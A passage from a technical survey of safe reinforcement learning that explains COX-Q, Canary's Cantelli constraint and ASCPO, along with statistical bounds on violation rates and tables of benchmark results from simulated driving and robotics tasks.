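Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, present COX-Q, which combines a different cautious critic with a limit on exploration. (This Li and the Li of *Trust Region Masking* are different people.) Each critic predicts a range of possible future costs instead of a single average. COX-Q pools all the critics' predictions and drops the lowest few. If the pooled predictions are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, their mean is 4, and dropping the zero raises it to 5. For reward, COX-Q drops the highest predictions.

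Off-policy methods often collect data with a policy that explores more than the one they are training, which can cause harm during training. When the predicted cost is under the limit, COX-Q explores in the direction of higher reward but shortens the step to keep the predicted cost within the limit. When the predicted cost is over the limit, it looks for a direction that raises reward and lowers cost. Both rules depend on the critic, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot control the cost of exploration while the critic is inaccurate.

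In navigation tasks with rare costs, dropping low predictions slowed learning too much, so Li and colleagues instead used an upper estimate of the average cost in the worst tail. The critics still underestimated the cost early in training, and the policies exceeded the cost limit in both training and tests. The estimates later improved, and the cost settled below the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, rather than exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

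They also trained policies for three simulated driving scenarios: overtaking, crossing an intersection and turning at a T-junction. The table adds up the results. The on-policy method is a Lagrangian version of PPO. ORAC is an earlier method that explores without a cost limit, and here it uses the same kind of critics as COX-Q.

| Method | Collisions in 6,000 test runs | Test runs that timed out | Collisions and other unsafe events in training |
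|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy Lagrangian | 709 | 0 | 14,179 |
| SAC-Lag | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q and ORAC had a little over half as many test collisions as CAL, which suggests that the distributional critics helped. COX-Q improved on ORAC mainly by avoiding timeouts and having fewer unsafe events in training, though CAL had the fewest of these. The researchers trained each method only once per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance.

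None of the methods came close to meeting the constraint. A collision had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01, which allows about one collision in 1,000 runs, ignoring discounting. COX-Q had 22 per 1,000. Li and colleagues chose such a strict limit to keep the constraint active throughout training, so the results can be used to compare the methods' safety but don't show that any method was safe enough.

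### Fresh data, simultaneous bounds and new runs

A more cautious critic makes selection errors less likely but gives no estimate of how likely they still are. Three methods deal with selection more directly.

Using one dataset for the search and another for the final check, as in the Seldonian procedure, removes the selection effect. In the example with 100 policies, the chosen policy would pass a check on fresh data only 2.3 per cent of the time, no matter how many policies the search had considered. The protection weakens if the developer keeps trying new candidates on the same test set. With ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe policy, the chance of at least one mistake is 40 per cent. Fresh data from the data policy have the same gaps as the original data, so the shift error remains.

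Testing each of 100 policies at 0.05 per cent keeps the total chance of error across all of them to 5 per cent. This holds even if the errors are dependent and the search and the test use the same data. In the example, the margin rises from 1.64 to 3.29 standard errors, so a policy needs an estimate below 0.067 to pass, instead of 0.084. A policy with a true cost of 0.08 would then pass 10 per cent of the time, down from 64 per cent if it were the only candidate.

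The margin grows slowly with the number of candidate policies, reaching about 5.3 standard errors for a million. But a margin that wide relies on the normal approximation far into the tails, where it may be badly wrong, especially for weighted costs. A neural network can also represent a continuous range of policies, so a bound covering all of them must depend on how flexible the network is.

**New runs of the chosen policy** remove both the shift error and the selection effect, provided that the runs played no part in choosing the policy. If the cost is too high, the algorithm can correct the policy in the next update, but the harm has already happened by then. In the driving experiment, the on-policy method had about three times as many unsafe events during training as COX-Q over the same number of steps.

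For a robot that can do damage, a sensible order is to use a cautious critic to search for a policy, test one candidate on held-out data that cover its behaviour, and only then run it a few times under supervision.

### What a clean record proves

A policy with a low expected cost can still cause rare severe harm, which may not appear in a batch of runs. For example, a policy that has a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 and none otherwise has an expected cost of only 1, and a batch of 100 runs will contain no harm about 90 per cent of the time.

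Such a batch still provides some evidence. If each run has a violation with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A hundred clean runs therefore show only that the violation probability is below about 3 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million clean runs. If only violations have a cost, and that cost is at most C_max per run, the expected cost is at most 3C_max/n.

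The formula assumes someone chose the policy before seeing the runs. If an algorithm runs each of 100 policies 100 times, and each policy has a 3 per cent chance of a violation per run, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one policy will show no violations.

#### Clean runs from another policy

If the runs come from the data policy, 3/n bounds that policy's violation probability. The target policy's probability is the average of w × V over the data, where w is the trajectory's importance weight and V is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

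√(D × p), or about √(3D/n) after n clean runs,

where D is the mean squared weight, which must be known. One cannot simply replace n with the effective sample size, n/D, because the violations might be concentrated in the trajectories with the largest weights.

Suppose 10,000 runs of 20 steps contain no violation, and the weights are distributed as in the three-state example. The data policy's violation probability is below 0.03 per cent. For a target policy with a boldness of 0.145, D is 1.56 and the bound on its violation probability is 2.2 per cent, about 70 times higher. For a boldness of 0.3, D is about 1,560 and the bound is 68 per cent, so the 10,000 runs provide almost no evidence about the target policy's safety.

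### Limiting the tail instead of the average

Tangri and Calliess compare three constraints on C, the total cost of a run, where ℓ is the cost limit and ε is a small probability:

- Expected cost: the average of C is at most ℓ.
- Violation probability: C exceeds ℓ in at most a share ε of runs. They call this a value-at-risk constraint.
- Tail average: the average of C over the worst share ε of runs is at most ℓ. This is conditional value at risk.

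The table applies them to four invented policies, with ℓ = 10 and ε = 5 per cent.

| Cost of a run | Expected cost | Chance of exceeding 10 | Average of the worst 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 or 9.5, equally often | 4.75 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Usually 5, but 200 in 2 per cent of runs | 8.9 | 2% | 83 |
| Usually 0, but 50 in 10 per cent of runs | 5 | 10% | 50 |

All four policies meet the limit on expected cost. The limit on violation probability rules out only the last one, because a cost of 200 counts the same as a cost of 11. The limit on the tail average also rules out the policy that sometimes has a cost of 200. Any policy that meets the tail-average limit also meets the violation limit, because if more than 5 per cent of its runs had costs above 10, the average of the worst 5 per cent would also be above 10.

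Stricter constraints are also harder to estimate, because a violation rate depends on the few runs that exceed the limit, and a tail average depends on the worst fraction ε of runs.

#### Deriving the Cantelli constraint

Tangri and Calliess use only the mean μ and variance σ² of a run's cost, rather than estimating its tail directly. Cantelli's inequality gives the largest tail probability that any distribution with that mean and variance can have.

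It has a short proof. If C is at least x above its mean, then (C − μ + u)² is at least (x + u)² for any u ≥ 0. The average of (C − μ + u)² is σ² + u², and a non-negative quantity can reach a given value with a probability of at most its average divided by that value. Hence

P(C − μ ≥ x) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(x + u)².

The best choice is u = σ²/x, which turns the right-hand side into σ²/(σ² + x²). Setting x = ℓ − μ gives

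P(C > ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

Requiring this to be at most ε and rearranging gives the Cantelli constraint:

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ ≤ ℓ.

For ε = 2 per cent, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs were normally distributed, about two would be enough.

#### Estimating it from the current policy's runs

The Canary algorithm extends the CPO update, which requires quantities that are sums of costs over steps. The mean cost of a run has this form, but the variance does not, because it depends on the average of C², where C is the total cost of a run.

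The solution is to keep a running total, y_t, of the discounted cost before step t. Adding the next cost, γ^t c_t, raises the square of the total from y_t² to (y_t + γ^t c_t)², an increase of γ^t × (γ^t c_t² + 2y_t c_t). These increases add up to C². For undiscounted costs of 1, 0 and 2, the increases are 1, 0 and 8, which add up to 9, the square of 3.

Each step therefore has an augmented cost, γ^t c_t² + 2y_t c_t. It depends on earlier costs, so Tangri and Calliess add y_t and γ^t to the state. The usual surrogate then estimates how the average of C² would change under a new policy, using only the current policy's runs. Because σ² is the average of C² minus μ², the constraint becomes

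(1/ε − 1) E[C²] + 2ℓμ − μ²/ε − ℓ² ≤ 0.

The remaining difficulty is μ², which is the square of an average and not an average over runs. Canary squares the surrogate for μ.

Each update then works like CPO's, including the recovery step, but applies the Cantelli constraint as well as the limit on the mean. If the Cantelli constraint is the only one that cannot be met, the update comes as close to meeting it as possible.

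#### How noisy the estimates are

Tangri and Calliess compare estimators by relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true quantity. For N runs and up to constant factors, they find the following:

| Constraint | Relative variance | Runs that contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability p | 1/(pN) | Those that exceed the limit |
| Tail average | 1/(εN) | The worst share ε |
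| Cantelli | 1/(fN) | Those with any cost |

Here f is the probability that a run has any cost. In a batch of 1,000 runs with p = 1 per cent, ε = 2 per cent and some cost in every run, about 10, 20 and 1,000 runs contribute, respectively. As ε shrinks, only the Cantelli estimate stays stable. Measurements in one of the test environments showed the same pattern.

This advantage requires frequent costs. If the only cost is a rare disaster, f is as small as the probability of the disaster. Even frequent minor costs do not help if they are unrelated to the severe ones. Suppose every run has a cost of 1, except for one in 10,000, which has a cost of 1,000. Every run contributes to the Cantelli estimate, but about 90 per cent of the time a batch of 1,000 contains no severe runs and gives an estimated variance of zero. The analysis excludes such cases by assuming a bound on how much the costs and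 their squares vary relative to their averages.

#### Results in three environments

Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times in three simulated environments, with a violation threshold of ε = 2 per cent. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs with a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot reaches targets while avoiding hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid where icy tiles have a cost. CPO limits the violation probability directly, while CPPO and CVaR-CPO limit the tail average. Each cell gives the average violation probability late in training, the share of runs that met the threshold, and the reward.

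| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.00 |
| CPO | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |

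Canary had the lowest violation probability in every environment and met the threshold in 82 of its 90 training runs, but CVaR-CPO met it just as often on PointGoal. Canary's reward was 28 to 38 per cent lower than CVaR-CPO's, although the difference on PointGoal could be due to chance.

Much of Canary's safety came from the looseness of Cantelli's inequality. In every EcoAnt and PointGoal run, the policy broke the Cantelli constraint on average over the second half of training, but nearly all of these runs still met the 2 per cent threshold. This looseness protects against estimation errors, including those that selection makes more likely, but it also rules out safe policies. The invented policy with a cost of 0 or 9.5 never exceeds the limit of 10, yet Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 45 per cent of its runs exceed it.

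Assuming that costs were normally distributed would have greatly underestimated the rate of violations. A normal distribution with the mean and variance of Canary's costs predicts violations in about one run in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. The actual rates were about two million times higher on EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher on PointGoal.

The theoretical bound on Canary's violations does not explain these results. Like CPO's bound, it grows with 1/(1−γ)², so it is infinite for the undiscounted costs used in the experiments.

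### Limiting the worst step

A limit on total cost can allow one very dangerous moment in an otherwise safe run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the largest cost at any single step. Their example is a self-driving car, which should never save time by getting too close to a pedestrian.

Their algorithm, ASCPO, turns this maximum into a sum by recording the highest cost so far and counting only increases. If the costs are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the increases are 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to 5. ASCPO then requires

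mean + k × variance ≤ w,

where the mean and variance are those of the largest step cost in a run, and w is the limit. By Cantelli's inequality, the largest step cost stays within w with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy has. The formula requires ψ to be above zero, but a policy that always has the same largest cost has a variance of zero. Without a known value for ψ, choosing k does not give a known probability.

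The constraint also rejects policies that are safe enough. Suppose a harmful step has a cost of 1, all other steps have a cost of 0, the limit is 0.5, and harm is acceptable in up to 2 per cent of runs. Even with the best k for each policy, the constraint accepts only policies that cause harm in less than about 0.5 per cent of runs.

Zhao and colleagues prove that every update meets the constraint with the chosen probability, but the proof uses worst-case quantities that are hard to compute. In practice, they replace some maxima over states with averages and tune other terms as settings. They report that this made training more stable and improved the results, but the theorem does not cover the version they ran.
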